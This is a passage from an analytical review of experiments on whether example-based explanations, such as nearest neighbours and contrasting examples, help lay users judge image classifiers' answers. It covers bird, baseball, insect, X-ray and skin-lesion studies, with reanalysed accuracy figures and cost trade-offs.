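Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but their data do not establish this. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether the explanations increased belief or people simply tend to agree when they are unsure. They left out such a group because they had withheld the species names, to stop people relying on prior knowledge, and people without explanations would have had nothing to go on.

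*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that *HIVE* asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely. It further objects that *HIVE* sorts the patches by class and hides their activation values, although many of these classifiers do not work that way. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because the originals overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Their results are therefore evidence about the simplified displays, but lay users were unlikely to have coped better with the originals.

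In another task, participants saw explanations for four classes at once and had to pick the correct class. For photographs that the models had classified correctly, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People can get some information from comparing classes, at least with ProtoPNet. The researchers did not run this task with photographs that the models had misclassified.

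Participants still liked having explanations. They said a model without them would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### One example from each of the likeliest classes

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, changed which classes the examples come from. Their Probable-Class Nearest Neighbors are the training images closest to the query from each of the classifier's most probable classes. A display of five contains one photograph of the predicted species and one of each of the four next most probable species.

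The method also improves the classifier itself:

1. The classifier $C$ gives the query $x$ a probability for every class, and the method keeps the ten likeliest classes.
2. For each of these classes $y$, it retrieves the training image $n_y$ whose representation is closest to the query's.
3. A separate network, the comparator $S$, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether the query and $n_y$ belong to the same class. It learned to do this from pairs of images, including pairs from different classes that the classifier found hard to separate.
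4. The method multiplies the two numbers and picks the class with the highest product:

$$s_y=C_y(x)\times S(x,n_y)$$

For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the classifier gave 57% to indigo bunting, 24% to blue grosbeak and 16% to the correct species. The comparator's scores for the same three species were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. Multiplying the two sets of scores gives 0, 0.09 and 0.16, which moves the lazuli bunting from third place to first. On the full bird test set, this procedure raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. Images from rival classes therefore contain useful information about errors, at least for a program that has learned which differences matter.

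Lay users may not be able to extract that information. To test this, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues recruited people at their own institution and asked each to accept or reject the labels of 30 bird photographs. The photographs came from a random sample of 300 that the improved classifier had labelled correctly and 300 it had labelled wrongly. One group saw the five nearest neighbours from the predicted species, and the other saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely species.

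The two groups had 33 and 27 people according to the main text, but 35 and 25 according to the appendix. The published results cover 990 and 810 judgements, which matches the main text at 30 judgements per person.

| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
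| All judgements correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People shown examples of only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the classifier's wrong answers. People shown contrasting examples rejected more than twice as large a share of the wrong answers, but their acceptance rate for right answers was 11 percentage points lower. Both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the published standard deviations describe variation between participants, the difference for wrong answers is more than six times its standard error, and the difference for right answers is more than three times its standard error.

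The ten-point gain in overall accuracy is slightly inflated, though, because the first group happened to see a larger share of wrong answers (53%, compared with 50% for the second group) and was much worse at judging wrong answers than right ones. If half of the answers had been wrong for both groups, the scores would have been 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about eight points.

Contrasting examples might have made people more suspicious without making them any better at judging. A simple calculation tests this. Suppose the people who saw only the predicted species had gone back and rejected, at random, one in eight of the answers they had accepted. Their acceptance of right answers would have fallen to about 80%, the same as in the other group, but they would have rejected only about 32% of the wrong answers, not 49%. The contrasting examples therefore did give people information. (How much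 is less certain, because someone who becomes stricter would probably turn down the least convincing answers first and do better than chance.)

This information was probably available because the correct species was usually on the screen. The original bird classifier ranked the correct species first for 85.86% of photographs and among its top five for 97.48%, so the top five included the correct species for about 82% of its errors. In those cases, a person can spot the error by noticing that another bird on the screen looks more like the query, without knowing how much the predicted species can vary.

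However, the design both added four examples from other species and cut the examples of the predicted species from five to one. Under the Generalized Context Model, either change alone would lower acceptance. A third group shown only one example of the predicted species would have isolated the effect of adding the other species.

A group that saw no examples would also have been useful. The closest substitute is the control group of Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, who judged birds from the same collection with only a label and confidence score. They accepted 89.9% of right answers and rejected 41.2% of wrong ones, averaging 65.5%. The group with contrasting examples averaged 64.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and classifiers, and the control group had seen six photographs of the predicted species before each question. But it leaves open the possibility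 that contrasting examples only undo the harm caused by neighbours from one class.

### What the results mean for an accurate classifier

Half of the answers in the bird experiment were wrong, but the classifier is normally right 88.59% of the time. Out of 1,000 ordinary answers, about 886 would be right and 114 wrong. If people responded to these at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw only the predicted species would reject 25 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, while those who saw contrasting examples would reject 56 of the wrong answers and 179 of the right ones.

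The first group would then decide correctly about 83% of the time and the second about 76%. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would be correct 88.59% of the time. In this calculation, both kinds of explanation make people less accurate than the classifier alone, and the kind that did better in the experiment lowers their accuracy more.

People who see contrasting examples catch 31 more errors per 1,000 answers than the other group, but they also reject 99 more right answers. They reject more than twice as many answers overall, and their rejections are equally reliable, since about 24% of the rejected answers are wrong in both groups.

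Whether more doubt is worth having depends on the error rate and on what each mistake costs. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, and let $r$ be the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. Contrasting examples are better than examples of the predicted class when

$$r\,e\,(0.4931-0.2228)>(1-e)\,(0.9099-0.7978)$$

The left side is the benefit of catching more errors, and the right side is the harm from rejecting more right answers. If both mistakes are equally bad, $r$ is 1 and contrasting examples are better only when more than about 29% of answers are wrong. Few people would want to rely on a classifier with that error rate. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to 7.7%, and if it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 2%.

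The next table gives the total cost per 1,000 answers from the bird classifier, counting each rejected right answer as 1.

| Policy | Accepting a wrong answer costs 1 | It costs 5 | It costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 114 | 571 | 2,282 |
| Judge with examples of the predicted species | 168 | 523 | 1,853 |
| Judge with contrasting examples | 237 | 468 | 1,336 |
| Reject every answer | 886 | 886 | 886 |

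For this classifier, showing contrasting examples is the best of the four policies when accepting an error is between about 3 and 12 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Below that range, it is better to accept everything. Above it, accepting an error is so harmful that nobody should act on the classifier's answer alone, whatever examples come with it. Showing examples of the predicted species is almost never the best policy.

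In the table, rejecting a wrong answer carries no penalty. In practice, someone has to deal with every rejected answer, perhaps an expert who names the bird. If every rejection, justified or not, carries a penalty of 1, contrasting examples beat examples of the predicted species only when the penalty for an accepted error is above about 4.2, instead of 3.2.

All this assumes that people would respond to an accurate classifier as they did in a test where half of the answers were wrong. If a long run of right answers made them less suspicious, the results for contrasting examples would move closer to the results for accepting every answer.

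In the experiment with dogs, the effect of neighbours depended on the mix of photographs. Neighbours lowered people's accuracy in the test, but when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen estimated accuracy for the mix in the original collection, the group with neighbours did best, at 82.88%. Most of the reversal comes from dogs that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. These made up one sixth of the unaltered photographs in the test but 71% of the original collection, and neighbours raised people's acceptance of the correct labels from 87% to 97%.

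That 82.88% is also better than accepting every label, which would have been right about 77% of the time. It is slightly better than the 81.14% scored by an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is at least 50%. The comparison with the rule is only approximate, because the estimate for people leaves out the roughly one-fifth of photographs with in-between confidence scores. Still, it suggests that neighbours can help non-experts who also see the classifier's confidence, when the classifier is often wrong.

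### Leaves, defendants and incomes

Similar experiments on how people take advice from machines have produced mixed results for examples. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) obtained one of the more encouraging results in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* Their 33 participants classified leaves from ten plant species with the help of a program that was right 71% of the time. Yang and colleagues define appropriate trust as following right recommendations and not following wrong ones, so an increase in trust alone does not count as a success.

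Their displays included leaves from other species as well as the predicted one. The method that selected them, called Escape Routes, works as follows:

1. It links the query and every training leaf to their nearest neighbours, typically eight each.
2. It finds the shortest paths through these links from the query to the other leaves.
3. It cuts each path off at the first leaf that belongs to another species.
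4. It removes any path that never reaches another species.

The remaining chains are short. Each starts at the query, passes through leaves of the predicted species and ends just across the boundary with another species. A non-expert can follow the change between species in small steps and see its direction, which a single marginal example cannot show.

Participants saw the selected leaves in a grid, a tree or a network of links, either as photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of the leaves' measured features. Yang and colleagues also included a condition without explanations. They report that every explanation improved trust and that people using the program with explanations made much better decisions than either people or the program alone. Whether participants saw photographs or charts had a strong effect, and the layout had a moderate one. Explanations that were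 hard to understand could lead to misplaced trust.

The program was wrong 29% of the time. By the rates from the bird experiment, this is the error rate at which contrasting examples start to do more good than harm, if all mistakes are equally bad. A classifier this weak makes many errors for people to correct. Participants also received feedback on performance, which strongly affected their trust. All six displays included leaves from other species, so the study cannot show whether those leaves or the examples in general produced the benefit.

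Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, got a less favourable result. They compared four types of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land. Most people have some opinion about reoffending but almost none about forest cover. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations did none of these things. Examples were also worse than feature-based explanations at getting people to rely on the model appropriately.

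*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite ranking. In the study, 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes from personal data and occupations from short biographies. Feature explanations, which show how much each piece of information contributed to the model's prediction, increased over-reliance, while examples reduced it. People who were shown examples also made better decisions than either people or the model made alone.

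Each explanation in this study consisted of two similar training examples, shown with the model's prediction and the true label, so a user could see when the model had been wrong about a similar person. The participants' comments suggest that some of them took such errors as a sign that the prediction they were judging was unreliable. Others used the examples to form new ideas about which features mattered. The examples also interfered less with participants' first impressions than feature scores did.

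Those first impressions were probably quite good. The researchers chose tasks that the general public could reason about, and nearly three quarters of the participants had graduate degrees. About the same share either used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Someone who already has a sense of what a well-paid person's record looks like can use a mislabelled neighbour to decide whether to overrule the model. Someone who sees two unfamiliar birds with the same kind of labels would learn that the classifier makes mistakes with birds like these, but would still have to guess the query's species.

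## Experiments in which people predict the classifier or label cases themselves

Participants can go along with a classifier's answer if they see it, so prediction and labelling tasks withhold it. In one experiment that set both tasks, examples made people better at predicting the classifier but worse at labelling cases themselves.

### Predicting a baseball classifier

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, recruited 149 people online to work with a program that sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball". Most of the "not baseball" photographs showed other sports. For each photograph, participants gave their own label, predicted the program's label and then learned its answer. They did this for three blocks of 20 photographs. In the first block, everyone saw only the photographs. In the other two, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest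 neighbours, which could come from either class.

The program used a neural network to turn each photograph into 4,096 numbers. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, then used those numbers to choose a label. To find the neighbours, the researchers reduced the 4,096 numbers to a position on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. A map like this loses much of the information that the random forest used, so neighbours on it are only a rough guide to the label.

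| Block | Correct predictions out of 20, no neighbours | Correct predictions out of 20, neighbours from block 2 | Own labels correct, no neighbours | Own labels correct, neighbours from block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | about 98% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | about 98% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | about 98% | 93.4% |

The difference in the last block is statistically reliable, but the program was right on 14 photographs in every block. Someone who could recognise baseball and always predicted that the program would be right would therefore have scored 14. The group without neighbours scored lower because they tried to predict the errors and often expected them on the wrong photographs. Seeing neighbours raised people's scores from below 14 to just above it.

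Participants used the neighbours. Their predictions were better than the other group's when most of the four neighbours belonged to the class that the program chose, and worse when few did.

The fall in people's own accuracy surprised the researchers. For two photographs, 73% and 56% of people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who didn't. Both groups learned the program's answers, so this feedback alone can't explain the fall. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours changed how people perceived the photograph, and that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves.

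The misclassified query at 5.3 in the numerical example shows how the same neighbours can help someone predict the classifier and also lead them to mislabel the case. Two of the query's three nearest neighbours are As, so someone who goes by the majority will correctly predict that the classifier outputs A. If they also label the query by majority, they will wrongly label it A. The two boundaries disagree between 5.0 and 5.6, so anything that helps a person predict the classifier in that range will lead them to the wrong label if they also rely on it to label the case.

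A person who knows the domain can, in principle, use the neighbours to predict the classifier's output and ignore them when labelling the image. The participants in this experiment had a good idea of what baseball looks like, yet their accuracy still fell by five or six percentage points. Non-experts have no firm opinion of their own to weigh against the neighbours, so they are likely to mistake the way the classifier separates the classes for the real difference between them.

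The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked many photographs whose neighbours came from the other class. Participants also answered the two questions one after the other, and some may have carried their reasoning from the first to the second.

### Predicting a classifier from one's own answer

People asked to predict a classifier's output mostly expect it to agree with them. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Their 631 participants looked at photographs from ImageNet and predicted which of two classes a network had assigned to each. Some also saw two examples of each class, some saw heatmaps, and some saw both.

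Bayesian Teaching, the method that selected the examples, treats an explanation as a lesson. A second network stands in for the human learner, and the method favours sets of examples from which this simulated learner would arrive at the classifier's answer:

$$P(S\mid \hat{y},q)\;\propto\;L(\hat{y}\mid q,S)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $S$ is a possible set of examples, and $L$ is the probability that the simulated learner gives to $\hat{y}$ after seeing the set. If the classifier is wrong, the method looks for examples that would lead the learner to the same wrong answer. That makes sense for predicting the classifier, but it would be a bad way to choose examples for someone who wants the true label.

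Two thirds of the classifier's answers in this experiment were wrong. Participants without explanations correctly predicted 85% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. With examples and heatmaps, the figures were 79% and 44%, and participants' overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. This is still poor, since someone who recognised every photograph and always predicted that the classifier would choose the other class would have scored 67%.

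Heatmaps made people better at predicting the classifier's errors, but examples did not, even though they came from both classes. When the classifier was right, people did better with well-chosen examples than with random ones, but there was no reliable difference when it was wrong. Examples helped most with unfamiliar classes that the classifier had labelled correctly. Two pictures of each of two terrier breeds can teach a person to tell the breeds apart, and so to predict a classifier that labels them correctly, but the pictures do not show where the classifier goes wrong.

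*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared a familiar domain with an unfamiliar one. In the familiar domain, an app used facts such as people's weight and the units of alcohol they had drunk to judge whether they were over the legal limit for driving. The app in the unfamiliar domain judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, using the same logic and values but giving the facts technical names such as "PNEC rating".

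Participants first studied 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a sentence explaining it. The sentence was either causal (the driver was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach) or counterfactual (he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty one). They then saw 16 new cases without decisions. In two of the four experiments, the researchers reversed every decision the app made, so it was always wrong about alcohol. The table shows how often people's answers matched the app's. Guessing would give 50%.

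| Task | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the app, decisions reversed | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision, decisions reversed | 43% | 53% |

People learned very little about either the alcohol app or the chemical app from 16 explained cases. They did worse than chance at predicting the reversed alcohol app, although they had just seen it get 16 cases wrong. They evidently kept relying on what they knew about drinking. They knew little about the chemicals, and their answers stayed near 50% whichever version of that app they had studied.

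The helpfulness ratings are consistent with these results. When the apps worked normally, participants found the explanations about alcohol more helpful than those about chemicals. When the researchers reversed the decisions, participants found the alcohol explanations less helpful. The claim that someone was under the limit because of an empty stomach is obviously wrong, but a similar claim about a PNEC rating sounds plausible to a non-expert.

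The type of explanation mattered less than the domain. In the first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In the second, their own decisions were somewhat more accurate overall after counterfactual explanations, but they were more accurate in only 8 of the 16 cases and less accurate in 6. All the cases were close to the legal limit, which made them hard even for people who knew the subject. The explanations were sentences about a single feature, not retrieved neighbours, so the study is better evidence about the effect of familiarity than about the choice of examples.

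### Why success at predicting may not carry over to decisions

People predicting a classifier's answer have to study the explanation because they have little else to go on, whereas people making the decision themselves can ignore it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether this difference matters by running both tasks with the same 24 photographs of food. In both tasks, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate.

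The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of similar plates and the other half with a list of ingredients it had supposedly recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the actual fat content, and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves. Of the 102 participants, 65 received explanations.

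| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust when predicting (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when deciding (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, but people making actual decisions handled the AI's errors much better when they saw similar plates. They trusted the AI more when they saw ingredient lists, even though the lists left them with more wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accepted the recommendation without checking the lists because checking them took more effort. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

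They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Most preferred the similar plates, as participants in the prediction task had. Having to talk about an explanation probably makes people focus on it, so this popular research method can also mislead researchers about how people normally use explanations.

The gain in the baseball experiment, from 12.8 correct predictions to 14.3, is therefore weak evidence that neighbours would help anyone decide when to overrule the program. The food experiment does not contradict the finding that neighbours hide errors from non-experts, because everyone knows something about food. In one error, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and four pictures of fries make that mistake easy to see.

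Buçinca and colleagues found that examples worked better than ingredient lists. They do not report how often people without explanations overcame the AI's errors, so their result does not show that examples reduced over-reliance. With explanations of either kind, people were right 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every recommendation.

### Labelling a case from one example per class

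In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked participants to label images themselves without seeing the classifier's answer. With each image, participants saw one training example from each of two classes. One task was to tell butterflies from moths, and the other was to tell chest X-rays of people with pneumonia from normal ones. The participants had no medical training but received brief instructions on reading an X-ray.

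This display includes a contrasting example. Such examples helped people reject wrong bird labels in the accept-or-reject experiments, but here their usefulness depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The table shows the percentage of queries that people labelled correctly. Guessing would get 50% right on average.

| How the two examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
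|---|---|---|
| Nearest in each class, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random member of each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in each class, network matched to human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifier correctly labelled about 97% of the images in both tasks. Yet people did worse with its nearest neighbours than with random examples in the butterfly and moth task, and no better in the X-ray task.

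An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that only antennae separate moths from butterflies, that people mainly notice colour, and that each feature has a value from 0 to 10. The query is a moth with antennae 1 and colour 2. The classifier has learned to use only antennae, so the nearest moth has antennae 1 and colour 9, and the nearest butterfly has antennae 4 and colour 3. To a person, the butterfly looks far more like the query, so they label the query a butterfly. The classifier was right, and both examples were the nearest of their class by its measure, but the person did not see that the query and the example moth had matching antennae.

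If a network measures distance on both features, it retrieves a different moth, with antennae 1.5 and colour 2.5. This moth also looks closer to the query than the butterfly does, so the person now gives the right label, but still without noticing the antennae. If the collection had contained a butterfly with antennae 4 and colour 2, the network would have retrieved that butterfly, and the person would have been wrong again.

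### Training with triplet judgements

To bring the network's distances closer to human perception, Liu and colleagues collected triplet judgements. A person sees a reference image and two candidates, and chooses the candidate that looks more like the reference. Eighty people gave 4,000 such judgements about butterflies and moths, and 100 people gave 2,000 about X-rays. The researchers then trained a network to minimise a combination of two errors:

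$$\lambda\Bigl[-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p(y\mid x)\Bigr]+(1-\lambda)\Bigl[\sum_{(r,s,u)}\max\bigl(d(r,s)-d(r,u)+1,\;0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first bracket is the usual classification error, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the true class $y$ of an image $x$. The second is a penalty on the triplets, where $r$ is the reference, $s$ is the candidate that the person found more similar to it, and $u$ is the other candidate. The penalty is zero if $u$ is at least 1 further from the reference than $s$ is, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. For example, if the distances are 2 to $s$ and 2.4 to $u$, then $u$ is only 0.4 further away and the penalty is 0.6. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5, so both errors counted equally.

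Some people had judged an image from the wrong class to be more similar than one from the right class. These judgements made up 16% of the total for the insects and 21% for the X-rays. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the network without them, and used one such version in the insect experiment. These versions learn only from human judgements that do not conflict with the labels.

Training on triplets did little harm to classification accuracy. The network for butterflies and moths was still 97.5% accurate, and the versions trained on X-rays were between 95.4% and 97.1% accurate, compared with 97.3% before triplet training.

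It is unclear why people's answers improved so much. In a separate test, people compared the old and new neighbours from the predicted class and said which looked more like the query. They chose the new ones 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and only the insect result differs reliably from 50%. Such a small difference can hardly explain a rise from 60.5% to 95.3%. The rest would have to come from the example of the other class, but people did not compare the old and new versions of that example. A simulated observer did, and rated the new ones more similar to the query, which should have made the choice harder.

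The insect figures also come from only 40 test photographs and one trained network of each kind. Retraining the networks could change which neighbours they retrieve, so the exact size of the gain deserves less weight than the finding that an accurate classifier can supply unhelpful neighbours.

Other research confirms that the mismatch is common. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people and networks to pick the odd one out of three images. When all three came from the same category, most networks agreed with the majority of people in 46–58% of trials. Guessing would give 33%, and the ceiling is about 66% because people don't always agree with one another. Further training on simulated human judgements raised the networks' agreement to 59–63%.

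However, people do not share a single standard of similarity for a classifier to match. In Li, Groos and Bent (2026, *Aligned Machine*), 115 people decided which of two pairs of items was more alike. Where exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they agreed only 53% of the time. Many of these comparisons involved unrelated things, so people would probably agree more about two moths. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reviews older psychological work showing that perceived similarity also changes with context. The features that distinguish a moth from a butterfly may be useless for telling two moths apart, and one fixed distance measure cannot suit both tasks.

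Matching the network to human perception does not give people knowledge they lack either. Liu and colleagues showed this with drawings of two fictional insects that differ in head and body size but not in tail or texture. A simulated person labelled each drawing by choosing the more similar of two examples. When this person weighted all four features equally, accuracy was 92.9% with ordinary neighbours and 100% with matched ones. When the person noticed only the tail and texture, accuracy was 75.3% and 75.9%. Matched neighbours therefore help little when someone looks only at the wrong features, and an English speaker comparing Kannada numerals may be in nearly that position.

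Ambiguous cases remain difficult even with a well-matched network. Liu and colleagues note that when the query lies close to the boundary between two classes, the nearest examples from each class may look too similar to the query and to each other for people to choose between them. They suggest showing more distant examples in such cases.

### Justification, neutral support and persuasion

Liu and colleagues distinguish three uses of examples. In justification, people see the predicted label and the nearest neighbour from the predicted class. In neutral support, they see the nearest neighbour from each class but not the predicted label, as did the participants in the table above. In persuasion, they see the nearest example from the predicted class next to the *furthest* example from the other class, to make the predicted class look like the obvious choice.

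Persuasion produced the highest accuracy. With the matched network, people labelled 97.8% of the insects and 90.0% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 95.3% and 79.1% under neutral support. The classifier was nearly always right, so persuading people to accept its answer usually led them to the correct label. If the display was equally effective when the X-ray classifier was wrong, people must have followed more than 90% of its errors.

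The experiment with fictional insects shows that persuasion can succeed without understanding. Under persuasion, the simulated person who noticed only the irrelevant features labelled every drawing correctly, because the classifier behind the display made almost no mistakes and the person had only to follow it. Liu and colleagues used persuasion only to test how well the network's distances matched human perception. They do not recommend it in practice because it encourages over-reliance.

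A high score for people's decisions does not by itself show that an explanation is good. An experiment also has to report what happens when the classifier is wrong. The experiment with butterflies and moths could hardly do this, because the network mislabelled only one of 40 photographs.

Neutral support also has a drawback, which is that people can make more errors than the classifier whose answer is hidden from them. With matched neighbours, people would mislabel about 209 of every 1,000 X-rays, while the classifier would mislabel between 29 and 46. Withholding the answer makes sense if people have useful knowledge that the classifier lacks, or if somebody must reach an independent judgement. For non-experts with an accurate classifier, it mostly removes the best information available.

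Justification can also turn into persuasion without distant examples. Suppose a developer keeps the original classifier but retrieves the neighbours with a second network that has learned only what people find similar. The neighbours will look convincing but have no connection with how the classifier reached its answer. Liu and colleagues regard this as persuasion and warn that it could deceive the user. Poché and colleagues say more generally that the system retrieving the cases must be coupled to the one it explains.

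### Whether matched neighbours still explain the original model

Liu and colleagues use a single network for both the label and the neighbours, so the neighbours reflect the representation behind the answer. However, this network is a new model, which may be as accurate as the original classifier but make errors on different cases. Its neighbours are evidence only about the new model, so a developer who wants to use them honestly has to replace the original classifier and test the new one.

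Training on human-like judgements can change a network's representation considerably. In one network that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined, images of lizards lay close to images of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background before this training, and close to images of other animals afterwards. Networks that had learned in quite different ways also came to resemble one another, so their nearest neighbours would presumably reveal less about what is peculiar to each network.

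If the original network misclassified a lizard as a plant, its nearest neighbours might be leaves with the same pattern of light and shade, and a developer could see from these what had gone wrong. Neighbours from the retrained network would more likely be other reptiles, which would help a lay user name the animal but hide why the original network had failed.

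## Studies of example-based explanations in working applications

In an experiment, the researchers choose the queries and know their true classes. People who use an application bring their own images and reasons for wanting an answer, and often nobody establishes the true class. Studies of applications resemble real use more closely than online experiments do, to varying degrees. One study tested explanations on visitors to a public website, others used prototypes in a laboratory, and another interviewed users of a real app about explanations the app does not offer.

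### Failed guesses in a drawing game

In the online game QuickDraw, people draw an object and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed 1,150 QuickDraw users two kinds of training example. Normative explanations are other people's drawings of the intended object, and comparative explanations are similar-looking drawings of other objects. Microsoft's design guidance page *Image recognition* reproduces a normative explanation for an avocado, made up of the drawings from which the network learned what an avocado looks like.

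When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve users' opinion of the system. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that the comparative examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people.

People who have just drawn an avocado know what it is, so they can see at once when the network misclassifies it. The game therefore cannot show whether examples lead people to accept errors. It can also retrieve examples of the true class after a mistake, which an identification app cannot do because the true class is what someone who photographs an unknown bird wants to find out. In this game the normative examples are contrasting examples, and the comparative ones are closer to the neighbours that Ford and Keane showed with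 misclassified numerals.

It is odd that people think more highly of a network just after it has failed, but a user who sees a page of recognisable drawings of avocados may blame their own drawing. If comparative examples lowered people's opinion of the network by showing what it confuses, the lower opinion may have been more accurate.

### Similar-image search for skin lesions

Medical researchers call a nearest-neighbour search for images "content-based image retrieval". In dermatology, such a search finds lesions from past cases that look like the patient's and shows them with their confirmed diagnoses. *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018) tested this kind of search with 16 graduate students who had no expertise in skin disease.

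The students spent ten minutes learning about four kinds of lesion: ordinary moles, seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths), and two cancers, basal cell carcinoma and melanoma. They then labelled 20 images without help and 20 with the 15 nearest images from a collection of 1,021. The search measured similarity using a neural network's features, following *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features* (Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, 2018). The neighbours could come from any of the four classes.

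| Type of lesion | Labelled correctly without similar images | Labelled correctly with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 62.5% | 90.0% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 36.3% | 23.8% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 61.3% | 71.3% |
| Melanoma | 46.3% | 61.3% |
| All | 51.6% | 60.9% |

(The paper prints 41.25% for melanoma without similar images, but its count of 37 out of 80 gives 46.25%. Its four counts with similar images add up to 197, and the total it reports is 195.)

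The overall improvement is statistically reliable across participants, but the two columns come from mostly different images. Sadeghi and colleagues describe one set of 20 images for each condition, with four images in both. Each set contained five lesions of each type, so one or two easy moles in the second set could explain much of the rise from 62.5% to 90%.

Seborrheic keratosis was the only class in which people did worse, though the fall was not significant. Sadeghi and colleagues think the collection contained too few examples of it. Suppose that a lesion is equally likely to be a mole or a keratosis, but the collection holds five times as many moles as keratoses with that appearance. About 12 or 13 of the 15 neighbours will then be moles, and a student who follows the majority will nearly always answer "mole". This would be sensible in a clinic where moles were five times as common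 among such lesions, but it is misleading in a test with equal numbers of each type. A non-expert cannot tell from the screen how common each class is in the collection.

The students also rated their confidence in each label. Seeing similar images raised their average confidence more for correct labels (from 71.6% to 78.2% of the maximum) than for wrong ones (from 67.2% to 69.7%). This is better than the rating experiments with Kannada numerals would suggest, perhaps because the neighbours came from every class and the students had to choose a label themselves instead of judging one. But even with the images, they mislabelled 31 of 80 melanomas, and people who are about 70% confident in their wrong answers may see little reason to ask for a second opinion.

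Sadeghi and colleagues recruited students partly as stand-ins for general practitioners. Informal feedback from these doctors suggested that they know about as little as the students do about dermoscopic images, the magnified pictures that skin specialists use, so doctors can be non-experts too.

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) reports that the best existing image search methods had not entered routine consultations, partly because clinicians could not interpret them and so did not trust them. Its method guides the search with maps of the image regions that matter most to a network's prediction, which raised retrieval accuracy from 77% to 84%. The study also included a test with readers at the dermatology clinic of the University Hospital Zurich. This matters because better search results help a patient only if the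 person looking at them draws the right conclusion.

Studies with clinicians need a way to decide who counts as experienced. In a 2025 study of skin cancer diagnosis with AI, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 readers first completed three introductory levels on a training website, and the researchers used their scores to sort them into low, medium and high experience groups. A test like this measures domain knowledge more directly than a job title does. However, the 11 readers in the lowest group had all chosen to join a website that teaches people to read dermoscopic images, so their results may not apply to someone who is worried about a mole and has never seen such an image.

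### Pathologists who steer the search

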